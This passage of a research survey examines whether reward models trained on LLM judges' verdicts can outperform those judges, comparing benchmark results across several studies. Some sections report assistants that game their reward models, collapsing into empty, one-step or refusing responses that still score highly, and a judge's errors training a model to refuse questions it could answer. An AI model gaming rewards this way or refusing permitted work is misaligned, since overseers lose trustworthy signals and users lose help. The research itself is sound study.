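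For the students in the unlabelled setting, though, the cue seems more likely to have lowered their scores than raised them. All their training responses came from language models, so they had no examples of human-written solutions winning. They also strongly prefer elaborate responses, as RM-Bench shows, and that preference should push them toward the wrong solution in the maths pairs. Zhou and colleagues report a single figure for reasoning, so readers can't check this against the code pairs alone.

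A better explanation is that the judges had to score maths and code without writing out any reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B agreed with a stronger judge on 79.8% of pairs when it answered directly and on 85.0% when it reasoned first. Maths scores given without reasoning probably contain many random errors, which training averages out. The students may therefore have surpassed GPT-4o as it was used here without surpassing GPT-4o at its best.

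The scoring of ties is a less likely explanation. On the length items of EvalBiasBench, another test in the same paper, the students' scores all correspond to whole points out of 17, while GPT-4o's 44.1% corresponds to 7.5. The judges apparently got half a point for a tie, and if the same rule applied on RewardBench, it didn't disadvantage them.

The full students also outscored their judges on IFBench, which tests whether a reward model can detect when a response breaks the instruction's constraints. They scored 57.9% and 57.7%, against 50.8% for GPT-4o and 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. These students apparently come from the unlabelled setting, which makes this the paper's best evidence that a student can surpass its judge without outside labels. The plain students scored slightly below their judges, at 50.2% and 52.5%, so the full students' lead came from the additions. But the judges scored barely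 above chance, so surpassing them required little. The untrained student scored 36.9%, well below chance. Either it systematically prefers the wrong response in these pairs, or the test counts ties as errors, which would make the trained students look better than they are.

### How strongly the students rely on style

*RM-Bench* (2024) has correct and incorrect responses in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing them in different ways shows how much a grader depends on style. Among the chat prompts, for instance, a concise correct response averages 40 tokens, while the incorrect responses in the two elaborate styles average 406 and 489. When both responses have the same style, their lengths are usually close, at 319 and 321 tokens for concise maths solutions. In this table, the last column is the accuracy when the correct response has the more elaborate style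 minus the accuracy when the incorrect one does:

| Model | Style favours the correct response | Same style | Style favours the incorrect response | Reliance on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 | 35.6 |
| Its student, plain, unlabelled | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 | 78.3 |
| Its student, full, unlabelled | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Its student, full, labelled | 87.0 | 68.9 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
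| Qwen3-14B as judge | 83.6 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 31.5 |
| Its student, plain, unlabelled | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 70.0 |
| Its student, full, unlabelled | 87.2 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 52.6 |
| Its student, full, labelled | 89.5 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Untrained student as judge | 69.6 | 49.4 | 34.3 | 35.3 |

Plain students score higher than their judges in the first column because they more than double the judges' moderate preference for elaborate responses. This stronger preference explains both the 91.9% score and the 13.6% score. When style gives no hint about which response is better, every student is less accurate than its judge.

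The theory predicts this amplification for students that can't reliably recognise the better response. The judges' preference for style may not be its only source. The training responses came from four chat models. If the better models also wrote longer and tidier answers, even an unbiased judge's verdicts would have taught the student to favour length and formatting.

The repaired pairs were meant to break this association. In the ablation with GPT-4o as judge, adding them made the student rely less on style but did not make it better at recognising quality. Accuracy rose from 19.0% to 34.6% on pairs where style misleads, fell from 90.9% to 79.8% where style helps, and went from 61.9% to 61.8% on pairs with matching style. With Qwen3-14B, the repaired pairs raised accuracy on pairs with matching style by two points.

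Results were similar on EvalBiasBench's length items, though there are only 17 of them. The two judges scored 44.1% and 47.1%. The plain students got one and two items right, and the full students got three and five.

### More labels and larger students

To see how much the number of labels matters, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 instructions instead of 10,000:

| Student (unlabelled setting) | RewardBench average, 1,000 → 10,000 | Same style, 1,000 → 10,000 | Style favours the incorrect response, 1,000 → 10,000 |
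|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's, plain | 50.3 → 70.3 | 47.8 → 62.3 | 10.3 → 13.6 |
| Qwen3-14B's, plain | 64.6 → 71.8 | 54.2 → 60.7 | 15.2 → 19.8 |
| GPT-4o's, full | 76.1 → 79.5 | 62.6 → 64.8 | 31.4 → 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B's, full | 76.4 → 80.2 | 61.2 → 66.3 | 31.9 → 34.6 |

The plain students had learned to favour elaborate responses by the first thousand instructions, when GPT-4o's student was right on fewer than half the pairs with matching style. After nine thousand more, it judged quality much better, but its preference for elaborate style had weakened only a little. This would be expected if its errors about quality were largely random and its errors from style were systematic. Two training-set sizes aren't enough to show where the plain students would level off. The full method needs far fewer instructions, but it gained only 3 or 4 points from a tenfold increase.

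Liu and colleagues ran the closest controlled study of the effect of student size. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples scored by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. These students write out a score instead of computing one with a linear layer, but they do the same job. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with the judge from 0.42 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a separate experiment with pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement rose from 79.8% to 90.0% when it answered directly, and from 85.0% to 94.8% when it also learned from the judge's written reasoning.

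No student in this study could surpass the judge, because Liu and colleagues define the judge's verdicts as correct. By any other standard, the agreement rates limit a student's possible lead over the judge on the same pairs to 10.0 and 5.2 points. *How2Everything* (2026) adds human labels to a similar set-up. It trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts about whether a set of instructions contains a serious failure. The student agrees with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the human-labelled items and with the majority of people on 80.5%. It can therefore lead or trail GPT-5 by at most 9.5 points on those items, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show which of the two is ahead.

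### An early comparison with human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on AI labels with ones trained on human labels, and then compared the assistants trained with each (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In the main experiments, the judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the reward model and the assistant were the extra-small version. In summarising Reddit posts, people preferred the assistant trained with AI labels to one without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. For the assistant trained with human labels, the figure was 73%, and people had no preference between the two assistants when they compared them directly.

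Lee and colleagues report how often the judge and the reward model each agree with people, but they measured the two on different pairs. They tested the judge on a sample of the training split, which for summaries included only pairs on which the annotators were confident, and the reward model on held-out pairs. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show which was more accurate.

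Comparisons between two judges or between two students are more reliable. On summaries, the judge agreed with people 76.1% of the time with a basic prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The students ranked in the opposite order, with 77.9% for the basic prompt and 74.2% for the detailed one, so a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a more accurate student. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports something similar with a very cheap labeller. It replaced GPT-4's labels on training pairs from two datasets with the verdicts of programs that encode judging rules. Reward models trained on these verdicts scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels.

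In Lee and colleagues' experiment, accuracy didn't predict usefulness either. People preferred summaries from the assistant trained with the less accurate student 59% of the time.

### Using the judge directly

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score the assistant's responses during training. Lee and colleagues tried this on the summarisation task with the extra-small PaLM 2 as judge, so the judge was no larger than the student. One assistant learned from a reward model distilled from that judge, and another learned from the judge's own scores from 1 to 10. People preferred the second assistant's summaries to the first's 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

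Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation loses some of the judge's information and that the reward model goes stale. The reward model learned from the initial assistant's summaries, and the assistant's summaries become less like those as training changes it. The judge wasn't trained on those summaries, so it can't go stale in the same way. Another difference is that the reward model learned from comparisons, while the direct judge scored summaries one at a time. The experiment is decent evidence that the judge was the better training signal, but a reward model could be more accurate than its judge on a fixed test and still be the worse signal for training.

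Liu and colleagues found a more severe version of the problem with a much stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. When they trained assistants on students that score responses without reasoning, most of the assistants eventually earned top marks from their student while their marks from the judge collapsed. This happened with students of every size, though generally later with larger ones. Assistants trained on students that had learned the judge's written reasoning avoided the collapse, but they did so with responses that refused the task and still got high marks from the judge. A similar trick worked on GPT-4.1, so a stronger judge wasn't a reliable standard either.

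Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a judge's systematic errors can grow even when the judge is used directly. They trained assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges of similar size to supply the reward. Under a strict threshold, one judge rejected 84% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training, Llama refused to answer 89% of the questions about former states that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 5% for present-day states. Training turned a difference of degree in the judge into nearly a rule in the assistant, much as the judges' moderate preference for style became nearly a rule in the plain students on RM-Bench.

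A few verdicts can be enough to make a model refuse questions it can answer. Yue and Vance took one judge's verdicts on 750 training questions and changed only those on twelve correct answers about former states. On unseen questions about former capitals that Llama knew, it refused to answer 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A majority vote of five judges led to about as many refusals as a single judge, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When a far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, supplied the reward, Llama refused none of these questions.

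## Experiments with self-generated or filtered judgments

In most of the experiments so far, the judge and the student started from different base models, so a student may have surpassed its judge because of knowledge already in its base model. Building the student on the judge's base model rules out this explanation. If such a student is more accurate than the judge, the gain must come from averaging out random errors, from making the verdicts on many items consistent with each other, or from information that the judge didn't supply.

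The judge may still have been used badly, as GPT-4o probably was when it scored maths without writing out its reasoning. A student can beat such a judge and still be worse than the same base model with a better prompt.

### A judge that makes its marks consistent

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without human labels or known answers. They built both the judge and the student on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

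The prompt tells the model to mark each step of a maths solution with a plus if it is correct and a minus if it isn't, and to write nothing else. Steps that build on a mistake are hard to call right or wrong, so the task is only to find the first mistake or to conclude that there is none. To score a candidate position $j$ for the first mistake, Gadetsky and colleagues put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$, and read off the probabilities that the model gives to these marks:

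$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For "no mistake", every mark is a plus and the first term drops out.

Suppose the wrong answer to the counting question has three steps: there are 33 multiples of 3, there are 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53. If the model's probabilities of a plus for the three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of a mistake in step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32, and the probability of no mistake is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49. The judge therefore picks "no mistake" and misses the double counting.

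For training, Gadetsky and colleagues join about 13 marked solutions into one text and average their scores. The model now reads the marks on earlier solutions, which serve as worked examples, before it predicts the later ones. If an earlier solution also counted something twice and has a minus at that step, the model may be more likely to predict a minus at 33 + 20 = 53. A set of marks that follows one sensible standard should therefore get a higher joint score than a set that follows none.

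Marking every solution as faultless or placing every mistake in the first step is also consistent, so both patterns can get a spuriously high joint score. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns. The penalty adds a little outside information, because it assumes that a fair share of solutions go wrong after the first step.

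The student is the same model with a small set of trainable weights and an output layer that gives the probability that each step is correct. For each batch, it proposes a position for the first mistake in every solution. The joint score of these proposals is the reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. A bonus for uncertainty keeps the student's predictions from becoming too certain too early. The training solutions come from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each step, but Gadetsky and colleagues did not use those labels. After training, the student evaluates one solution at a time, without the others as context.

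### Locating the first mistake

They tested the student on ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is built from 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems ranging from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts located the first mistake in each solution or declared it correct. Three annotators, out of at most five, had to agree on each label, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few agreed.

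Let $a$ be the accuracy on solutions with a mistake, where only the exact step counts, and $b$ the accuracy on correct solutions. ProcessBench combines them in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, whereas elsewhere it usually combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy. A grader that approves everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 100\%$, so its F1 is 0, while a plain average would be 50%.

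The table shows F1 scores for the student and for its base model used in three ways. The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who had the model discuss a solution paragraph by paragraph before naming the first wrong one:

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, marks only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Student of that judge | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
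| Judge, one written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| Judge, majority of eight critiques | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

The student beats the marks-only judge by 8.5 points on GSM8K and by 13.3 on OlympiadBench (the paper's appendix gives 14, from rounded scores). GSM8K has only 207 solutions with mistakes, so each F1 score there has a standard error of about 3 points, but the gains on the other datasets are far too large to be luck. Both accuracies rose on all four datasets, whereas one would have risen and the other fallen if the student had simply become stricter or more lenient.

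A student can clearly surpass a judge with the same base model, but this judge was weak. When the base model writes a single critique, it beats the student on three of the four datasets and on average, and a majority vote of eight critiques beats the student on all four. The student is still valuable because it achieves about five sixths of the average gain from writing a critique instead of marking without explanation, and it needs less computation because it doesn't have to write anything. But it doesn't surpass what the base model can do as a judge.

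The student kept some of the judge's tendencies after training. On Omni-MATH, the marks-only judge flagged errors in 56% of the correct solutions and the student in 52%, compared with 27% for a written critique. The student located more of the real mistakes on that dataset than the critique did (34% against 27%), partly, it seems, because it flags so much.

Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the student's gain to joint scoring, but their comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of training, which the student went through and the judge didn't. A student trained on scores for single solutions would also average out random errors, so comparing the two students' accuracy would show how much consistency across solutions adds.

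For comparison, a 7-billion-parameter maths model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5. That model has a different base and is half the size, so the 8-point difference is only a rough measure of the human labels' value.

Gadetsky and colleagues made a closer comparison with human labels by training the same architecture on them and using each reward model to pick the best of eight solutions. The final answers were right 60.1% of the time with the unsupervised model and 60.0% with the one trained on human labels. Eight published process reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes among them all.

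The two reward models differed more when they were used to train Qwen2.5-7B as an assistant. With the reward model trained on human labels, the assistant collapsed after about 30 iterations into empty or nonsensical responses that scored well. With the unsupervised reward model, it lasted about 100 iterations, then learned to write one correct opening step and stop.

To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised model to label the PRM800K solutions, then trained another reward model on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. The assistant trained with this reward model never gave empty responses, but it put the whole solution into a single step. This suggests that a reward model's exploitable weaknesses come mainly from the pattern of its labels and less from the training method, much as a student model learns its judge's systematic errors.

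### Filtering the judge's labels with known answers

Another way to label steps is to use the final answer, if it is known. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and if no completion reaches the known answer, the step is probably wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions per step and counted a step as correct if at least one reached the answer.

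These completion estimates mislabel some steps because they measure whether the model can still reach the answer from a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. After the faulty step "33 + 20 = 53", one completion in eight may subtract the overlap of 6 and reach 47, so the step counts as correct. On a very hard problem, all eight completions may fail after a good step, which then counts as wrong.

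Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions in this way and also had a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check them step by step. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter maths model on each set of labels. Their proposed remedy for the errors in both is agreement filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the completions place the first mistake at the same step. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

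| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, majority of eight critiques | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| 7B student, judge's labels only | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| 7B student, completion estimates only | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| 7B student, human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Released 7B student, filtered labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
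| Released 72B student, filtered labels | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The student trained only on the judge's labels trailed the judge by 12 to 16 points on every dataset, and it would still trail by 12 points on average if the judge wrote one critique instead of eight. The whole gap came from mistakes the student overlooked, which made it even more lenient than the already lenient judge. On GSM8K, for instance, the student located 44% of the mistakes and the judge 63%, while the student accepted slightly more of the correct solutions.

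The released students, by contrast, beat the judge by 12 and 17 points. The base model of the 72-billion-parameter student started out well behind, averaging 45.5 when prompted as a judge, compared with the judge's 61.2. Comparing this student with the judge is also the closest thing here to a test with a shared base model, since the judge is a general model of the same size from the same family.

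An invented example illustrates why agreement is a useful filter. Suppose the judge and the completions each find the right position in 60% of solutions, err independently, and spread their errors evenly over four wrong positions. They are then both right in 36% of solutions and make the same error in only 4%. Keeping only the solutions where they agree retains 40% of the data, and 90% of the kept labels are right. In practice, the discarded solutions will tend to be the difficult ones, and errors aren't fully independent.

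In the experiment with 860,000 solutions, filtering kept about 40% of the data. The student trained on these cleaner labels matched the one trained on all of the judge's labels but was still far from surpassing the judge. The released students learned from a much larger pool of about 500,000 questions with six to eight solutions each. Zhang and colleagues report no student trained on the judge's unfiltered labels at that scale, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from about 46 to 73.5 came from filtering and how much from having more data.

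Distillation alone doesn't explain the student's lead over the judge. The filter brings in outside information because the completion estimates depend on known final answers. Maths-specialised models wrote the completions, and their ability to finish a problem is also information that the judge doesn't have. The experiment does show that an answer key for whole problems, which is fairly easy to obtain, can help produce a student that locates mistakes within a solution better than its judge does.

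Some of the faults the student finds cannot be detected by checking the final answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step, and the released 7B student locates the fault in about 56% of them, compared with 33% for the student trained on human labels. Completions from such a solution will usually reach the right answer, so the estimates based on them rarely mark any step as wrong. If the judge marks the faulty step, its label conflicts with the estimates and the filter drops the solution. The student therefore probably learned to recognise faulty steps mostly from solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

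The labelling methods rank differently when the students select the best of eight solutions by score. Among the students trained on a single kind of label, the one trained on Zhang and colleagues' completion estimates did best, with 65.9% correct answers, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Only the final answer counts in this task, so a reward model is not penalized for tolerating faulty steps. A majority vote over the eight answers reached 66.2%, better than any of these students, but the released 7B student reached 67.6%.

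### Building pairs with a known winner

Known answers are available for maths problems but not for most of what people ask a chatbot. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) presented an early way around this. A model wrote pairs of responses in which one was meant to be worse, instead of judging which of two existing responses was better.

The model first answers an instruction normally. It then writes a closely related instruction and a good answer to it. For the counting question, the modified version might ask how many numbers are divisible by both 3 *and* 5. A polished explanation of why there are 6 such numbers would be a bad answer to the original question. Style doesn't reveal which response is worse, because both were written as good answers. A student trained on responses that the model was directly asked to make bad scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with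 83.8% for one trained using modified instructions.

Wang and colleagues built such pairs from about 20,600 instructions and sampled 15 judgments with written reasoning for each pair. They kept one judgment that picked the intended winner and dropped pairs that had none. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the selected judgments. The trained model judged the pairs again, and they trained the original Llama model on the new selection, repeating the process for five rounds. The resulting model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, so it is a trained judge rather than a reward model that scores each response.

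These are its accuracies on RewardBench and its four categories, and on two tests with human labels, MT-Bench and HelpSteer2:

| Round | RewardBench | Chat | Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
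| 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

The total gain on RewardBench is 12.9 points. The same model trained on human preferences from HelpSteer2 scored at most 87.0. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, with the last two adding 0.2 and 0.6 points. Changing only the order of the responses moved the final model's score between 88.3 and 88.9.

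Not all of this improvement can be credited to self-training. A different model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the response pairs and supplied the judgments for the first round, which brought the largest gain. When Llama generated both the response pairs and the judgments itself, one round raised its score by 6 points, from 75.4% to 81.4%.

Even those 6 points don't come purely from distillation, because the way each pair was built determines the verdict in its training example, and the judge contributes only the reasoning. Suppose the judge picks the intended winner in just 10% of its calls on some pair. A student that learned the judge's usual verdict would get the pair wrong. But the chance that at least one of 15 judgments is right is $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%, and the student learns from a correct one. Selection can therefore produce a correct training example from a pair that the judge usually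 gets wrong, so the judge's accuracy no longer limits the student's.

But the intended winner isn't always better. In the example Wang and colleagues give, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses calculate 35% in the same way and differ only in calling it a "difference" or an "increase". In the selected judgment, the judge finds no errors in either response and chooses the intended winner for its terminology. A student trained on many such judgments could learn to invent reasons for a preference.

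The gains also depend on how closely a test resembles the constructed pairs. Accuracy rose by 25 points in RewardBench's Hard category but by only 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and 1.1 on MT-Bench. Much of the Hard category comes from LLMBar, where many of the bad responses are good answers to a slightly different instruction, almost exactly like the bad responses in the student's training pairs.

The Safety gain needs another explanation, since the instructions all came from a reasoning category. Even training pairs made from grade-school maths problems raised Safety accuracy from 69.2% to 79.4%, although they could not have taught the model which requests an assistant should refuse. Llama probably had this information already but applied it poorly when prompted as a judge, so training on almost any correct judgments helped elicit it.

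### Later versions of the method

*Self-Taught Evaluators* discards every judgment that picks the wrong response. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds its pairs in the same way but trains the judge with direct preference optimisation on preferred and rejected reasoning, so a failed judgment can serve as a negative example. The model also drafts an evaluation plan for each instruction before it receives either response, and training improves both the plans and their execution. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) adapts self-taught evaluation to faithfulness in several languages.

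*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a strict same-base test. The 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 vision model writes all the responses and judgments itself. For image descriptions, it rewrites one of its responses to include errors, such as a wrong colour or number of objects. For questions with short answers, it answers many times, and the most common answer counts as correct if at least five responses agree on it. A judgment enters the training set only if it picks the intended winner with the two responses shown in either order.

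Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test for judging responses about images, started at 38.3% and was 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and 53.8% after the four successive rounds. On Multimodal RewardBench it rose from 49.9% to 53.9%. Lin and colleagues decided when to stop by watching these same two benchmarks, and the choice of round matters because accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped in the third. The scores are also low, since guessing would score about 50% on either test if contradictory verdicts carried no extra penalty.

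On Multimodal RewardBench, the gains correspond more closely to what the constructed pairs cover than they did for Wang and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.9% on questions about what an image shows, but only from 31.7% to 32.9% on safety, which neither the altered descriptions nor the majority answers were designed to test.

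## Open reward models reported to beat their judges

GPT-4 labelled several of the early open preference datasets, so it was the judge that reward models trained on them had to beat. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, reported that their 7-billion-parameter Eurus-RM-7B had done so. It agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-4 did on two sets of response pairs, AutoJ and MT-Bench:

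| Grader | AutoJ, code | AutoJ, maths | AutoJ, other | AutoJ, overall | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 69.2 | 51.4 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B without UltraFeedback and UltraSafety | 55.8 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 65.8 | 54.2 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 59.2 | 47.2 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
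| UltraRM-13B | 55.0 | 43.1 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 56.0 |

Eurus-RM learned only partly from GPT-4's verdicts. Of its roughly 803,000 training pairs, 340,000 came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, and 3,000 from a safety dataset, UltraSafety. The other 460,000 came from UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems with known solutions. In these pairs, the preferred response is the one with the correct answer, so for the counting question, 47 would be preferred to 53 however neatly the wrong answer was laid out.

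The version of Eurus-RM in the table's third row was trained without GPT-4's ratings but still beat GPT-4 by 3.3 points on MT-Bench, so more than a third of the full model's 9-point lead there doesn't require the judge's labels. On AutoJ, it trailed GPT-4 by 3.2 points and led only on maths. Restoring UltraFeedback (but not the safety data) raised the score by 5.4 points on MT-Bench and 7.0 on AutoJ. GPT-4's labels clearly helped, but reward models trained on them beat GPT-4 only when the answer key was also used.

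It is a bit odd that pairs about maths and code help so much with MT-Bench, where people judge chatbot conversations. One possible reason is that the correct solutions in UltraInteract came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo used for harder problems, while the incorrect ones came from four open models. A student could learn from these pairs to favour the style of OpenAI's models. If people also tended to prefer those models in the test pairs, the student would score well without judging correctness.

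Yuan and colleagues don't include a reward model trained from the same base on UltraFeedback alone, which would show how well a student can do with GPT-4's labels but no answer key. The nearest substitute is UltraRM-13B, from the UltraFeedback team. It scored 2.0 and 7.9 points below GPT-4 on the two tests, but it has a different base model.

### Copied baselines and an odd score

Yuan and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from two earlier papers, without saying which came from which. They also don't explain how ties or verdicts that change with the order of the responses were scored. This matters because GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 42.7% on AutoJ, while guessing would get 50% if every pair had a winner and the judge had to name one. Most likely, ties or contradictory verdicts counted as errors, and a reward model hardly ever produces either.

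If GPT-4 was scored in the same way, giving it half a point for each such verdict would erase Eurus-RM's 2.6-point lead on AutoJ if those verdicts made up 5.2% of the pairs. Erasing the 9-point lead on MT-Bench would take 18%, which seems less likely for GPT-4. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a test would also need about 1,300 pairs to distinguish the AutoJ lead from luck.

Starling-RM-34B is closer to a pure distillation of GPT-4, since it was trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses in the Nectar dataset. It led GPT-4 by 0.7 points on AutoJ but trailed it by 3.5 on MT-Bench, and the 7-billion-parameter version trailed on both. Even if the 0.7-point lead is real, it is weak evidence that the model surpassed GPT-4.

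Starling-RM-34B also beat GPT-4 on AutoJ's maths pairs, 54.2% to 51.4%, though neither did much better than guessing. When Yuan and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B to choose among 16 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, the chosen solution was correct 7.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random choice and 17.3% for Eurus-RM. They didn't test GPT-4 this way, but a reward model that selects worse than chance can't have learned much about correct maths from its judge.

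### What different kinds of label teach

A later experiment gives a cleaner view of UltraFeedback. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models in the same way on each of about 40 public datasets and tested them on seven benchmarks. Three of these students learned from very different kinds of label:

| Grader | Source of training labels | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench | Average of seven tests |
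|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback student | GPT-4's ratings | 64.4 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| UltraInteract student | Known answers | 60.0 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Chatbot Arena student | 100,000 votes by website users | 69.4 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | None | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 | 70.4 |

GPT-4o is a successor to the model that labelled UltraFeedback, so it is only a stand-in for the judge. It beat the UltraFeedback-trained reward model on six of the seven tests. The exception is JudgeBench, whose standard scoring rule counts a judge's contradictory verdicts as wrong.

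The Chatbot Arena student, trained without any judge labels, beat GPT-4o at predicting human votes and had the best score of all the single-dataset students on that test. The UltraInteract student had the best score of that group on PPE's correctness test. So a modest amount of the right outside information can be enough to beat a strong judge on one kind of test, or to come closer to it than the judge-trained students do. If a developer mixes such data with a judge's labels and reports only the combined result, readers will credit the judge's labels with gains that came from the votes or the answer key.

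The two 2024 models also did worse on the newer benchmarks than their earlier results suggested. Eurus-RM-7B averaged 64.9 and Starling-RM-34B 64.2, about 6 points below GPT-4o.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained

The strongest published claim concerns the reward models that Liu and colleagues themselves released, because they compared them with the whole group of judges used in labelling. The series has eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million response pairs from public datasets, each of which already had a label, and kept 26 million for training. They did this in two stages. The first covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds, each with these steps:

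1. **Human labels.** Annotators decide which response is better, following detailed guidelines. They may use search engines, run code and consult strong language models, but they make the final decision. These are the gold labels.
2. **Finding weak spots.** Liu and colleagues train a reward model on the pairs that judges have labelled so far and test it on the gold pairs. They then look for unlabelled pairs similar to those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
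3. **Guided judging.** For each new pair, a retrieval system finds up to eight similar pairs with human labels and puts them into the judges' prompt as worked examples. Each judge answers several times, and a vote within and then across the judges settles the label.

The second step looks up more new pairs when the reward model does badly. If it gives the correct response a probability $p$ of being better, the number of similar pairs is

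$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A misranked gold pair therefore adds eight new pairs, a gold pair with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and a gold pair with $p = 0.95$ adds only one.

The second stage handles the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on the human labels. The judges label only the pairs where the best reward model disagrees with the existing label, again with human-labelled examples in their prompt. A further filter keeps a label only if the gold reward model agrees with it and either the best reward model or the judges do too.

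For most of the data, then, the judges only confirmed or rejected an existing label. Human labels influenced the examples in the judges' prompts, the choice of pairs, the selection of the best reward model and the final filter. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million training pairs, but those labels influenced nearly all the others.

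Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental 8-billion-parameter model that used part of the discarded 14 million pairs. They reversed the labels on these pairs, so the rejected response became the chosen one.

### The reward models against the ensemble

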